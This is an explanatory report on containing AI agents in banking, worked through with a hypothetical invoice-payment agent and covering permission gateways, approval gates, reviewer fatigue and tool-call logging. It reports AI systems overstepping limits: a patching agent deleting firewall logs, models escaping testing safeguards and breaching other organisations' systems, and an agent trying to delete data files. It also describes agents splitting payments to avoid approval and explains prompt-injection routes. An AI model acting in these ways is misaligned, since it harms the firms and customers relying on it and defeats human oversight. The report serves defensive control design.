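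When software no longer receives patches, the bank has to replace it or bring it back into support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said this was especially important where outsiders can reach the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. FS-ISAC suggests a standing rule that all software must be on the current major version or the one before it. Replacing a core banking system can take years, so the bank may have to rely on segmentation to protect some old systems for a long time.

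FS-ISAC also advises a controlled delay before adopting new open-source software, so that others have time to find its flaws. A bank would have to exempt security fixes from that delay, or it would stay exposed to flaws that attackers already know about.

### Could AI-assisted repair favour defenders in the end?

The optimistic case assumes that many of the flaws now coming to light are old. Whitehouse expects a "forced correction" of the technical debt that has built up in software over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that in May he told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology. If those updates mainly fix old flaws, the wave should eventually subside as software makers work through them.

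Defenders also have an advantage over attackers because they can examine software before its release. A developer who uses an AI model to find a flaw in new code can fix it then, so it never adds to the patches that banks must install.

Suppose the hypothetical bank's systems contain 3,000 flaws that current models could find, and its developers and suppliers add 50 a month. The bank would need about 23 months to clear them at 180 repairs a month, or 12 months at 300. After that, it would need to fix only 50 a month, and fewer if AI review caught some before release. This assumes that models don't improve. A better model might find another 3,000 flaws in the same code, and AI tools that help developers write more software could also add more flaws.

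According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the defenders' advantage depends on trusted access to the models, rapid prioritisation and effective remediation. The FCA's review suggests that firms have the most trouble with remediation.

Attackers have fewer such dependencies, since they don't need a change committee's approval or a maintenance window. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a cyberattack needs no laboratory or controlled material, so someone can launch one from a laptop and expand it with easily available computing power.

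The transition could be hardest on firms that are slow to install patches. Attackers can learn about flaws from patches, so a bank that installs them at its old pace while software makers release them faster will have more publicly known weaknesses at any given time. Faster patching by software makers could therefore leave that bank worse off for several years, even if it makes software safer overall.

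AI could help firms that patch slowly to catch up by writing patches, generating tests and checking that repairs worked. Letting an agent install the patches too would save more time, but the agent would need permission to change live systems. The malicious employee in the cyber agencies' patching scenario exploited that kind of permission.

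## How do permission boundaries limit what an agent can do?

A permission boundary is a limit, enforced outside the model, on the systems and data an agent can reach and the actions it can take. A bank that lets an AI agent install patches, for example, has to decide which computers the agent may change and what else it may do on them. In the cyber agencies' scenario, the patching agent could also delete firewall logs, which its job never required. A permission boundary would have removed that ability. The limit still applies if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it.

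### Why the limit sits outside the model

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. A bank could write "never pay more than £2,000" in the agent's instructions, and the agent would usually comply. But any invoice or email the agent reads can contain text that contradicts the rule. The agent might also misread the rule and apply the limit to each line of an invoice instead of the total. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve their objectives.

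Small failure rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts to persuade it to break a rule, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the payment software rejects any amount above £2,000, repeated attempts won't get a larger payment through, because the software compares the amount with the limit and doesn't process the attacker's text.

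Credentials limit an agent in the same way. An agent with no login for the payroll database cannot read it, even if an email persuades it to try. This protection fails if the boundary software has a flaw or someone has left another password where the agent can find it. A capable model might find either, as the GPT-6 Astra models did when they broke into a test network with no known way in. The boundary therefore needs patching and testing like any other software.

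The Bank of England's article on harness engineering, published on 2 September 2026, supports the case for controls outside the model. It draws on discussions in a forum where firms share information about frontier AI. The Bank observes that safeguards in the model or its platform may be "only one part of the control design". Firms can add others through the harness, such as restrictions on use, isolated networks, monitoring and approval workflows. The article concerns AI tools for cyber defence and sets no policy, but its reasoning also applies to a payment agent, which is also a model inside a harness.

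The harness determines both how capable an agent is and how tightly the bank controls it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) found that mid-tier models in a good harness can match top-tier models on cybersecurity work. A bank therefore cannot judge an agent's risk from its model alone. Giving an old model one more tool may increase the risk more than switching to a new model.

### An agent that pays invoices

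Consider a hypothetical bank that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the contract and requests payment. Its permissions are as follows:

- It can pay only existing payees, which are suppliers whose account numbers are already on the bank's approved list.
- It can pay up to £2,000 at a time without approval. A larger payment waits for an employee.
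- Its payments cannot exceed £2.5 million a day in total.
- It cannot add a payee or change a payee's account number.

The ban on changing account numbers is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could replace an existing supplier's account number with a criminal's, and the approved list would offer no protection.

On an ordinary day, the agent pays 800 invoices worth £600,000 in total. The daily cap is much higher because many invoices fall due at the end of the month.

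To enforce these limits, the bank places a payment gateway between the agent and the payment system. The gateway checks each request and refuses or holds any that break the rules. Several other controls determine who can send requests to the gateway and what else the agent can reach.

### A separate identity for each agent

The invoice agent needs its own account in the bank's access system, one that no employee or other agent uses. If it used an accounts clerk's login, it would have all the clerk's permissions. The bank could not cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerk, and nobody could tell from the logs of its tool calls whether the agent or the clerk had made a payment.

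The Financial Stability Board proposes that firms give agents individual identifiers. It also suggests that, as the number of agents grows, firms adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". For example, the bank could give the invoice agent a named manager and a written job description, review its access regularly and cancel its credentials when it retires the agent.

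Treating agents like employees helps with accountability, but systems built for employees can give agents too much access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system that used agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The institution's access system had no process for matching credentials to one agent's task, so by default the agents received service accounts (accounts meant for software) with far more permissions than any single task required. Auditors later flagged those permissions because no job role justified them. The case shows how a bank could give its agents separate accounts and still leave them with far too much access, though a single deployment, described by people who worked on it, can't establish how common the problem is.

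Giving an agent too much access is also more dangerous than giving an employee too much. A clerk with unnecessary access to the payroll database may never open it, but an agent might use any available tool that seems to help with its task. A bank can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, all with the same permissions.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The Financial Stability Board would also apply this to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent creates to handle part of a task. Otherwise, an agent with narrow permissions could get around its limits by creating a sub-agent with broader permissions.

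The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. For example, a calendar bot may be able to see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Since nobody can predict everything an agent will need, a bank could start with too little access, record each blocked request, and add a permission only after an employee agrees that the task requires it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

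Credentials can also expire. An agent usually proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that other systems accept. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can copy one and use it from another computer. A thief who steals a credential at a random moment can use it for six months on average if the bank replaces it once a year, but for only five minutes on average if it expires after ten minutes.

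Short-lived credentials do little against prompt injection, however. An attacker who hijacks the invoice agent through a malicious email doesn't need to steal its token, because the harness keeps giving the agent new ones.

Permissions can become outdated too. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a customer support agent checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answers. An attacker compromises a scheduling component the agent uses, and the stored permissions let the attacker use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents. To prevent this, the payment gateway has to check the invoice agent's permissions at every tool call, so that cancelling them would take effect at the next call.

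The Financial Stability Board suggests "dynamic" access management, in which software grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time according to context. For example, the software might block the invoice agent from making payments overnight. This would give an attacker less time to act, but a mistake in the rules could stop genuine payments.

### Allowed tools and allowed inputs

The invoice agent needs only four tools: one to read an invoice, one to look up a contract, one to look up a payee and one to request a payment. The harness blocks calls to any other tool.

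The Financial Stability Board also suggests defining prohibited actions. On its own, a list of prohibited actions is weaker than a list of allowed tools, because the agent can take any dangerous action the bank forgot to prohibit. If the bank leaves a necessary tool off the allowed list, the agent fails to complete a task and someone notices. The allowed list still needs maintenance, since an update may add new functions to a tool that was harmless when the bank approved it.

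Even a short list of tools can give an agent too much power if one of them is too general. For example, a tool that runs any database command gives the agent access to the whole database. The bank's payment tool accepts only a payee number, an invoice number and an amount. The gateway takes the account number from the approved list and writes the payment reference itself. If the agent could write the reference, someone who hijacked the agent could use that field to send confidential information to a payee a few characters at a time.

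The bank can also restrict what the model reads. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, the model never received applicants' raw documents. Separate software first extracted the required fields and removed some personal data. On an invoice, those fields might be the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount, which leaves no obvious place for a paragraph of malicious instructions. Guda and colleagues warn that an attacker could still hide text inside an extracted field. This is much easier in a free-text field, such as a description of the work, than in one that accepts only digits.

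### Separate networks and limited running time

Network separation protects the bank if an attacker bypasses the agent's tools. For example, invoices often arrive as PDF files, and a flaw in the program that opens them could let an attacker run commands on the agent's computer. If that computer can connect only to the agent's four tools, the attacker cannot connect directly to the customer database or the core ledger.

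According to the Bank of England's article, firms generally regard putting powerful AI tools directly into live networks as riskier, and are exploring isolated copies instead. The Bank also distinguishes between access to source code and access to the systems that run it. For example, a model can look for flaws in a payment system's code without any connection to real payments. The invoice agent does need a connection to the live system, because its job is to make payments, and the gateway gives it a narrow one.

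Limits on session length restrict how long a problem can continue. The bank could start a new session for each invoice and end it after two minutes or 20 tool calls. Malicious text in one invoice would then not carry over to the next, unless the agent had saved it in a memory that lasts between sessions. The limit also helps when nobody is attacking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a fault in which agents keep replanning and passing tasks to one another until they strain the bank's systems.

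### What American banks have changed

Several large and mid-sized American banks tightened controls on their own agents after OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and reached other organisations' systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Four sources said banks were limiting what internal agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity.

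Fewer sources described the more specific changes. Two described stricter limits on credentials and authorised activities, and test environments isolated from daily operations. Two said that banks were bringing agents into their existing programmes for managing identities and access. Only one source mentioned limits on how long agents can work, blocks on their access to passwords and records, and backup plans for shutting an agent down.

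These changes closely match the layers above, which suggests that banks consider those layers practical. But Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not measure how many banks had made each change or how well the controls worked. Bringing agents into existing access programmes could also reproduce the problem Guda and colleagues found, unless banks adapt those programmes first.

Banks have less control over agents that belong to someone else. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted AI agents were accessing American bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were rushing to contain the risks. Reuters found that banks had already been blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts.

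A bank can set narrow permissions for its own agent, but an outside agent that uses a customer's login may be able to do anything the customer can. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* argues that delegated authority should be explicit, limited in scope and revocable. A British review, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, calls for each agent to have a verifiable identity, so that a firm can tell who is acting and for whom. The review acknowledges that the UK does not yet define agent identity.

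### What a hijacker could make the invoice agent do

Suppose a prompt injection succeeds completely, and the model requests whatever the attacker wants. The agent's four basic permissions would produce these results:

| What the hijacker tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new account | Blocked | The agent cannot add payees |
| Change a supplier's account number | Blocked | The agent cannot edit payees |
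| Pay an existing supplier £50,000 at once | Waits for an employee | The payment is above £2,000 |
| Pay an existing supplier £2,000 twenty-five times | Goes through | Each payment is within the limit |
| Make 1,250 payments of £2,000 in a day | Goes through | The total is exactly £2.5 million |
| Read suppliers' contracts | Goes through | The agent needs them to check invoices |
| Leave genuine invoices unpaid | Goes through | No permission forces the agent to pay |

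The bank could lose control of up to £2.5 million in a day. But most criminals would gain nothing by sending money to the bank's existing suppliers. To profit, a group would have to become an approved supplier, recruit one or take over a supplier's bank account.

An attacker who wants to cause disruption could do so without an accomplice by filling the daily cap with wrong payments. Genuine suppliers would then go unpaid until the next day, and the bank would have to ask many companies for its money back.

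A mistake could also cause serious harm within these limits. If the agent processed an ordinary day's invoices twice, it would pay out £1.2 million instead of £600,000. Every payment would go to a genuine supplier, and the total would be less than half the daily cap.

### When permitted steps produce a forbidden result

The main weakness of permission boundaries is that the gateway checks each request separately. The bank wants an employee to approve any £50,000 payment, but the hijacker can send the same amount without approval as twenty-five payments of £2,000, each within the per-payment limit. Only the daily cap restricts the total, and it allows 1,250 such payments.

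The DFSA treats permission boundaries as a question of authority, and asks whether a firm controls "intended outcomes" as well as permitted actions. The distinction matters more for agents than for most software, because a conventional payment program follows a sequence its developers wrote and tested, while an agent can combine permitted actions in an order nobody considered.

Permissions that look harmless separately can also put confidential information at risk when combined. The invoice agent can already read contracts. If the bank also let it email suppliers to resolve queries, a hijacker could use it to send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

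The problem is harder to see when the steps are spread across several agents. Suppose the bank adds a second agent that maintains supplier records. It can change account numbers but cannot make payments, so neither agent can redirect money by itself. An attacker posing as a supplier emails an invoice and a notice of new bank details. The records agent changes the account number, and the invoice agent then pays the attacker £2,000, which its permissions allow because the supplier is an existing payee.

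In this case the invoice agent relies on the records agent's work without checking it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this risk, so the bank has to consider what all its agents could do together, including through the records they share.

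### Limits on totals and outcomes

A cumulative limit caps the total of many actions. If the gateway allowed no more than £5,000 per supplier per day without approval, a single dishonest supplier could receive at most £5,000 a day instead of £2.5 million. A group would need 500 such suppliers to take the full £2.5 million in a day.

A patient attacker could still take £5,000 a day, or £100,000 over 20 working days. A monthly limit would reduce this further. The bank also has to count payments across all its agents, since three agents with separate £5,000 limits could pay the same supplier £15,000.

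Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Banks have long used it against fraud, partly because two people are harder to deceive or corrupt than one. Two agents may provide much less protection than two people. If an attack had a 1% chance of fooling each agent independently, it would fool both once in 10,000 attempts on average. If the agents used the same model and the same text always fooled both or neither, it would fool both once in 100. For the invoice agent, the bank could require an employee to make any change to an account number, after confirming it by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

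The bank can also check the outcome against records that the agent cannot change. Before releasing a payment, the gateway could look for an approved purchase order and an employee's confirmation that the goods had arrived. It could also refuse any payment that would take the total paid above the value of the order. This would stop duplicate payments and prevent a series of small payments from exceeding what the bank owes. It would not stop the fraud involving the records agent, because the bank does owe that money but the payment goes to the wrong account, so the bank needs separation of duties to prevent that fraud.

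Outcome checks are probably the strongest of these controls for this agent because they test whether the bank owes the money. However, they depend on accurate records, and they work less well for bills such as a law firm's fee or an electricity bill, which may have no fixed order value or delivery to confirm.

### The cost in usefulness

Each control sends some genuine invoices to employees. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to process an invoice from scratch, or two minutes to check and release a payment that the agent has prepared. Leaving aside the payments over £2,000 that already need approval, the daily workload might look like this:

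| Arrangement | Invoices that need an employee | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 800, at 10 minutes each | 133 hours |
| Supplier limit that stops 5% of invoices | 40, at 10 minutes each | 7 hours |
| Outcome check that stops 15% of invoices | 120, at 10 minutes each | 20 hours |
| Employee releases every payment | 800, at 2 minutes each | 27 hours |

The last arrangement resembles a stricter option from the Financial Stability Board, which suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the transaction. In this example, the arrangement would still save about 80% of the staff time. But an employee who has to release 800 payments a day may stop reading them carefully, and the bank would then be paying for a check that catches very little.

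Narrow permissions can be enough for routine work like this. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, the model had access to only selected fields, yet the system resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day. Manual processing had taken several days.

Permission boundaries hinder open-ended work more. According to the Bank of England's article, AI tools for cyber defence need source code, details of the firm's systems and information about its security controls to produce useful findings. The same material would help an attacker who compromised the tool. A bank can reduce that risk by withholding the material, but the tool's findings will then be less useful. Some banks may instead use fewer agents. One of Reuters' sources said that an incident in which an OpenAI model compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, had discouraged banks from adopting the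 latest models.

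## When should a human approve an agent's action?

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person or a separate check allows it. A bank needs one where a permission boundary would also block legitimate actions. For example, it can't ban its invoice agent from making large payments, because it owes some suppliers large sums, but it may not want the agent to make them alone. Human approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo and rare enough for someone to examine each one properly.

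The Financial Stability Board firmed up its advice in October 2026. Its final guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as synthetic employees, which JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* had opposed. It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A clerk who has handled 500 invoices well can be trusted somewhat more with the next, but an agent with the same record might still misread it in a way no clerk would.

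### How an approval gate works

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for £9,000 and the agent requests the payment. Because the amount exceeds £2,000, the payment gateway stores the request, returns a pending status to the agent and adds the request to an employee's queue. The agent can carry on with other invoices, but it cannot release this payment.

The employee needs to see what will happen if they approve. For this payment, that means the supplier's name and account number, the amount, the invoice, the purchase order and the reason the gateway stopped it. The account number and purchase order should come from the bank's own records, because a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

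An accurate approval request can still leave out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that coding agents often ask users to approve a command without showing what it will do to their files. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

The approval must also apply to one exact payment. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for an employee to approve a genuine payment and then change the account number before the money leaves. The gateway can prevent this by computing a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if the payee, account number, amount or invoice number changes. The employee's approval covers only that fingerprint. Just before paying, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and refuses the payment if the two codes differ. Each approval works once and expires after, say,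 four hours.

The fingerprint would stop the payment if the bank's records agent changed the supplier's account number after the approval. It would not help if the agent changed the number before the approval, because the employee would then be approving the wrong account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study that uses the term "approval laundering" for failures to tie approval to execution in coding agents.

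If the employee refuses approval, the gateway should block that invoice until a person reopens it. An agent that is told only that its request failed may try again with a smaller amount, because it still has a task to complete. JPMorgan Chase advises firms to assess whether an agent stops or hands over to a person, instead of retrying repeatedly, when it cannot finish a task safely.

For a payment, no answer should count as a refusal. If nobody answers within the four hours, the gateway can pass the request to a deputy and cancel it if the deputy doesn't answer either. Paying a supplier late usually costs little, whereas a gate that released payments when time ran out would give attackers a reason to time their attacks for public holidays.

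### Choosing the triggers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks any action on a prohibited list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. For the invoice agent, the gateway would block an attempt to add a payee, allow a small payment to an established supplier, and send any action that nobody had anticipated to an employee.

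Firms can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. JPMorgan Chase adds the sensitivity of the action and its effect outside the firm. In practice, a bank has to turn these ideas into conditions that software can check:

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A payment above £2,000 | Easy to measure | The agent can split a payment |
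| Irreversibility | A payment the bank cannot recall | Stops harm that no later response could repair | Someone has to judge what the bank can undo |
| New payee | The first payment to a supplier, or to a changed account number | Catches money going somewhere new | Misses fraud by an established supplier |
| Sensitive data | Sending a contract outside the bank | Catches harm that involves no payment | Depends on accurate labelling of data |
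| Change of permissions | A new tool or a higher payment limit | Stops an agent from widening its own powers | The approver may not understand the technical change |

Amount is a weak approval trigger by itself, though it is the most obvious one for a payment agent. A £300 payment to an account number that changed yesterday deserves more attention than a £9,000 payment that the bank makes every month. Some harmful actions involve no payment. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a Financial Stability Board case study in which a large life insurer found that testers could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Permission changes should always need approval because they can weaken every other limit.

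Specific triggers also matter because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Staff would therefore interpret an instruction to refer "high-impact" decisions to a person in different ways. They are much less likely to disagree about whether an account number changed in the past 30 days.

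### Splitting a payment to avoid the gate

Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent to send £9,000 to a dishonest supplier. A single payment would wait for an employee's approval, but five payments of £1,800 would each fall below the £2,000 threshold and go through. Even without an attacker, an agent that has found that large payments take hours might split them to finish its work sooner.

The daily limit of £5,000 per supplier closes most of this gap. The first two payments, which total £3,600, still go through without approval. The third would raise the supplier's total to £5,400, so the gateway stops it and sends it to an employee, who should see the earlier payments alongside it.

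With a daily limit of £2,000, the supplier would receive only the first £1,800. But the gateway would also stop genuine payments to any supplier that sends several small invoices in a day. Neither limit would catch one payment of £1,800 a day for five days, so the bank needs a monthly limit as well.

### Six forms of human oversight

An approval gate is one of several ways for people to oversee an agent. The Financial Stability Board described six in its June draft:

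| Form | Meaning | Possible use with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | An employee releases every payment |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor, and people remain in control | Software flags unusual invoices for an employee |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or only when necessary | The agent refers invoices it cannot match to a contract |
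| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Managers choose the £2,000 limit |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the AI | The security team suspends the agent's credentials |
| Contestability | People can appeal against the AI's outputs | A supplier disputes a refusal to pay |

A bank can combine these forms. The £2,000 gate applies human-in-the-loop oversight to large payments and lighter supervision to small ones. The Board considers it appropriate for a human to approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.

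The same draft acknowledges that watching agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as firms use more agents. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards one goal and make a mistake in any of them.

Even a gate that covers only a few actions can create a lot of work. On the busiest day of the month, the invoice agent might make 5,000 payments, 200 of them above £2,000. If an employee needs three minutes to review each payment, reviewing those 200 would take ten hours. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 250 hours, which would require about 33 people working seven and a half hours each.

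If the bank gives the 200 payments to one employee with seven and a half hours available, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each and no time for a break. The bank could instead raise the limit to £5,000. If only 60 payments exceed that, the review takes three hours, but the agent can then make a £4,999 mistake without anyone checking it.

The Board also suggests dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a transaction above a certain value. Using it for all 200 payments would double the work to 20 hours. If only ten payments exceeded £50,000, a second approval for each would add half an hour in total.

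Financial firms have used this problem to argue for flexibility. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the Board not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It said automated controls and alerts may be more sustainable for lower-risk uses than manual reviews that add no value. GFMA's members would save money with fewer manual reviews, but the figures for the invoice agent support the argument, since the bank would gain little by having 33 people approve small payments to familiar suppliers.

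### Do people catch bad requests?

An approval gate works only if reviewers refuse bad requests. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes them less likely to do so. So does approval fatigue, which sets in when reviewers see so many requests that they begin to approve them without reading them.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants saw an AI agent's permission requests, including seven for actions that overreached. The human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40%), and another group, labelled AUTO, approved 142 of 308 (46%).

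A third group wrote its own permission rules. Its members approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, but they saw only the actions that their rules sent for approval, so this figure doesn't show that writing rules made them careless. In the initial sample of 94 people, the overall share of overreach this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than in the human-in-the-loop group (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A bank that writes its own permission rules should test them on overreaching requests before relying on them.

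It would be alarming if a reviewer at a payment gate approved 40% of the requests that should be rejected. Also requiring approval from a second, independent reviewer with the same error rate would reduce this to 16%. The improvement would be smaller if the second reviewer trusted the first, as colleagues often do.

People also check less carefully when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction required extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A gate that lets an employee approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse would encourage the same behaviour. The bank could require equal effort for both, for example by asking the employee to select the purchase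 order that justifies a payment before approving it.

Bank staff may be less prone to automation bias than participants in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their field. A payments clerk has the relevant expertise, but may still rush when there are 200 payments to release before going home.

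Fatigue is easier to see among people who use coding agents at work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. These are counts of reported problems, so they don't show how often review succeeded.

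Sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so the gate has to be selective about which requests it sends for review. Suppose ten of a bank's requests in a day are bad. A narrow gate sends the reviewer 50 requests, including eight of the bad ones, and an alert reviewer refuses 90% of those eight, or about seven. A broad gate sends 1,000 requests, including all ten bad ones, but a tired reviewer refuses only 40% of the ten, or four. The paper's own results come from modelling, not from studies of people, so a bank would have to measure when its own reviewers tire.

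The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends, and JPMorgan Chase also recommends looking for such patterns. But an employee who approves everything may be right if every request was sound. The bank can check whether she catches bad requests by planting some that should be refused, with a safeguard so that no money leaves the bank. If she refuses only 12 of 20 planted payments, she is missing 40% of them. This would also meet GFMA's standard that firms judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists.

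Attackers could also tire reviewers deliberately. Stephen T, who responded to the Board's consultation as an individual, describes attackers sending many harmless requests to get reviewers used to approving without thinking. The gateway could limit this by suspending the agent if it sends far more approval requests than the bank expects.

### When waiting for approval is dangerous

Requiring human approval can slow an emergency defence as well as a harmful action. Suppose an attacker hijacks the invoice agent at two in the morning and makes a £2,000 payment every ten seconds, spread across many suppliers. An alarm goes off, but only an on-call manager may suspend the agent, and she takes 40 minutes to respond. In that time the agent makes another 240 payments, worth £480,000. Software authorised to suspend the agent within a minute would limit the loss after the alarm to £12,000.

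Whether to wait depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *L* the extra loss from waiting when it is genuine, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The bank should act immediately if:

***p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)**

In this example, *L* is £468,000. If suspending the agent by mistake costs £5,000 in staff time and late payments, the bank should suspend it whenever the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. If shutting down the whole payment system by mistake costs £5 million, the bank should do so immediately only if the alarm is at least 91% likely to be genuine.

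A bank can therefore approve the suspension in advance and leave the shutdown to a person. The Financial Stability Board's draft supports part of this by suggesting that firms use AI to automate their incident response playbooks, which set out the steps security staff follow. JPMorgan Chase proposes circuit breakers that can halt an agent or revoke its access, and suggests that firms set thresholds for using them on agents that support critical services.

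Advance approval should be as specific as approval of a payment. For example, it could allow software to suspend the agent's credentials if the agent makes more than 50 payments in ten minutes outside office hours, and require the software to alert the on-call manager. If the manager doesn't answer, the software's action stands and the agent stays suspended. An unanswered payment request has the opposite result, because the requested action is blocked, but in both cases no money leaves.

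The bank should limit advance approval to actions it can reverse. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs was supposedly doing defensive work, but nobody could recover that evidence unless a copy existed elsewhere. A person should also approve restoring the invoice agent's access, because an attacker would want that access restored.

Attackers might trigger an automatic suspension on purpose to stop a bank from paying its suppliers. The bank can reduce the damage by keeping enough trained staff to make urgent payments by hand. But if each invoice takes 10 minutes, those staff could not process 5,000 in a day.

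### Can one AI check another?

A second AI model could do some of the reviewing. Before the gateway released a payment, the model would compare the request with the invoice and the bank's records, then either allow it or refer it to an employee. If it referred 1% of the 4,800 smaller payments on the busiest day, employees would have 48 more to review, which would take about two and a half hours. The Financial Stability Board accepts that AI may sometimes have to do the monitoring, but says institutions and individuals remain accountable.

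The main objection is that the checker may share a flaw with the agent. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* warns that a checker may use the same models, data or other dependencies as the system it evaluates. A malicious invoice that fooled the agent might then fool the checker too.

Certavixx, a technology vendor, wants the checker to be structurally independent, with separate accountability. Choosing a model from another developer may help, though the same text could still fool both models. Giving the checker different information is probably more effective. If it sees only the payee number, amount, purchase order and payment history, hidden text in the invoice cannot reach it directly. Ordinary software could do much of this checking and would be easier to test.

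The bank must also decide what the checker may do. If it can only stop payments that would otherwise go through automatically, a fooled checker leaves the bank no worse protected than having none, unless employees have become less careful because they trust it. Letting it approve payments above £2,000 in place of the employee is much riskier, because an attack that fooled both models could then get a large payment sent without any person seeing it.

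## How can a firm detect anomalous tool use?

An approval gate holds only the actions a bank has selected for review. The invoice agent's small payments go through without review, so the bank needs another way to notice when something is wrong. Anomalous tool use means tool calls that depart from an agent's task or normal pattern in type, order, volume or target. Software can detect some of it, but harmful calls are so rare that even an accurate detector may raise far more false alarms than true ones.

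### What to record

Detection starts with a record of every tool call. If the invoice agent pays a stationery supplier £1,800, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the bank can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 14, version 3.2 | Which copy to suspend |
| Task | Invoice 20417 | Whether the call served the task |
| Authority | Standing permission to pay up to £2,000 | What allowed the payment |
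| Tool | Payment request | What kind of action it was |
| Inputs | Payee 3381, £1,800 | Where the money went |
| Result | Accepted, with a payment reference | Whether the payment happened |
| Time | 02:14:07 | The order and pace of calls |

Firms can easily log tool calls without linking them to decisions. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe, nobody could trace the logged calls to the customer decisions they had influenced. Internal auditors, rather than security testers, found the problem. The remedy is to put the same case identifier on every record of a case, including messages between agents, because one agent may retrieve a document that another uses to reach a decision.

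The law can also require these records. When a lender rejects an applicant, American credit rules require it to describe accurately the factors it considered. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically.

The payment gateway or another part of the harness should write the record, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could erase the evidence, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs. *CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026), a design for a security platform for financial firms, proposes an append-only log, where software can add entries but not remove them.

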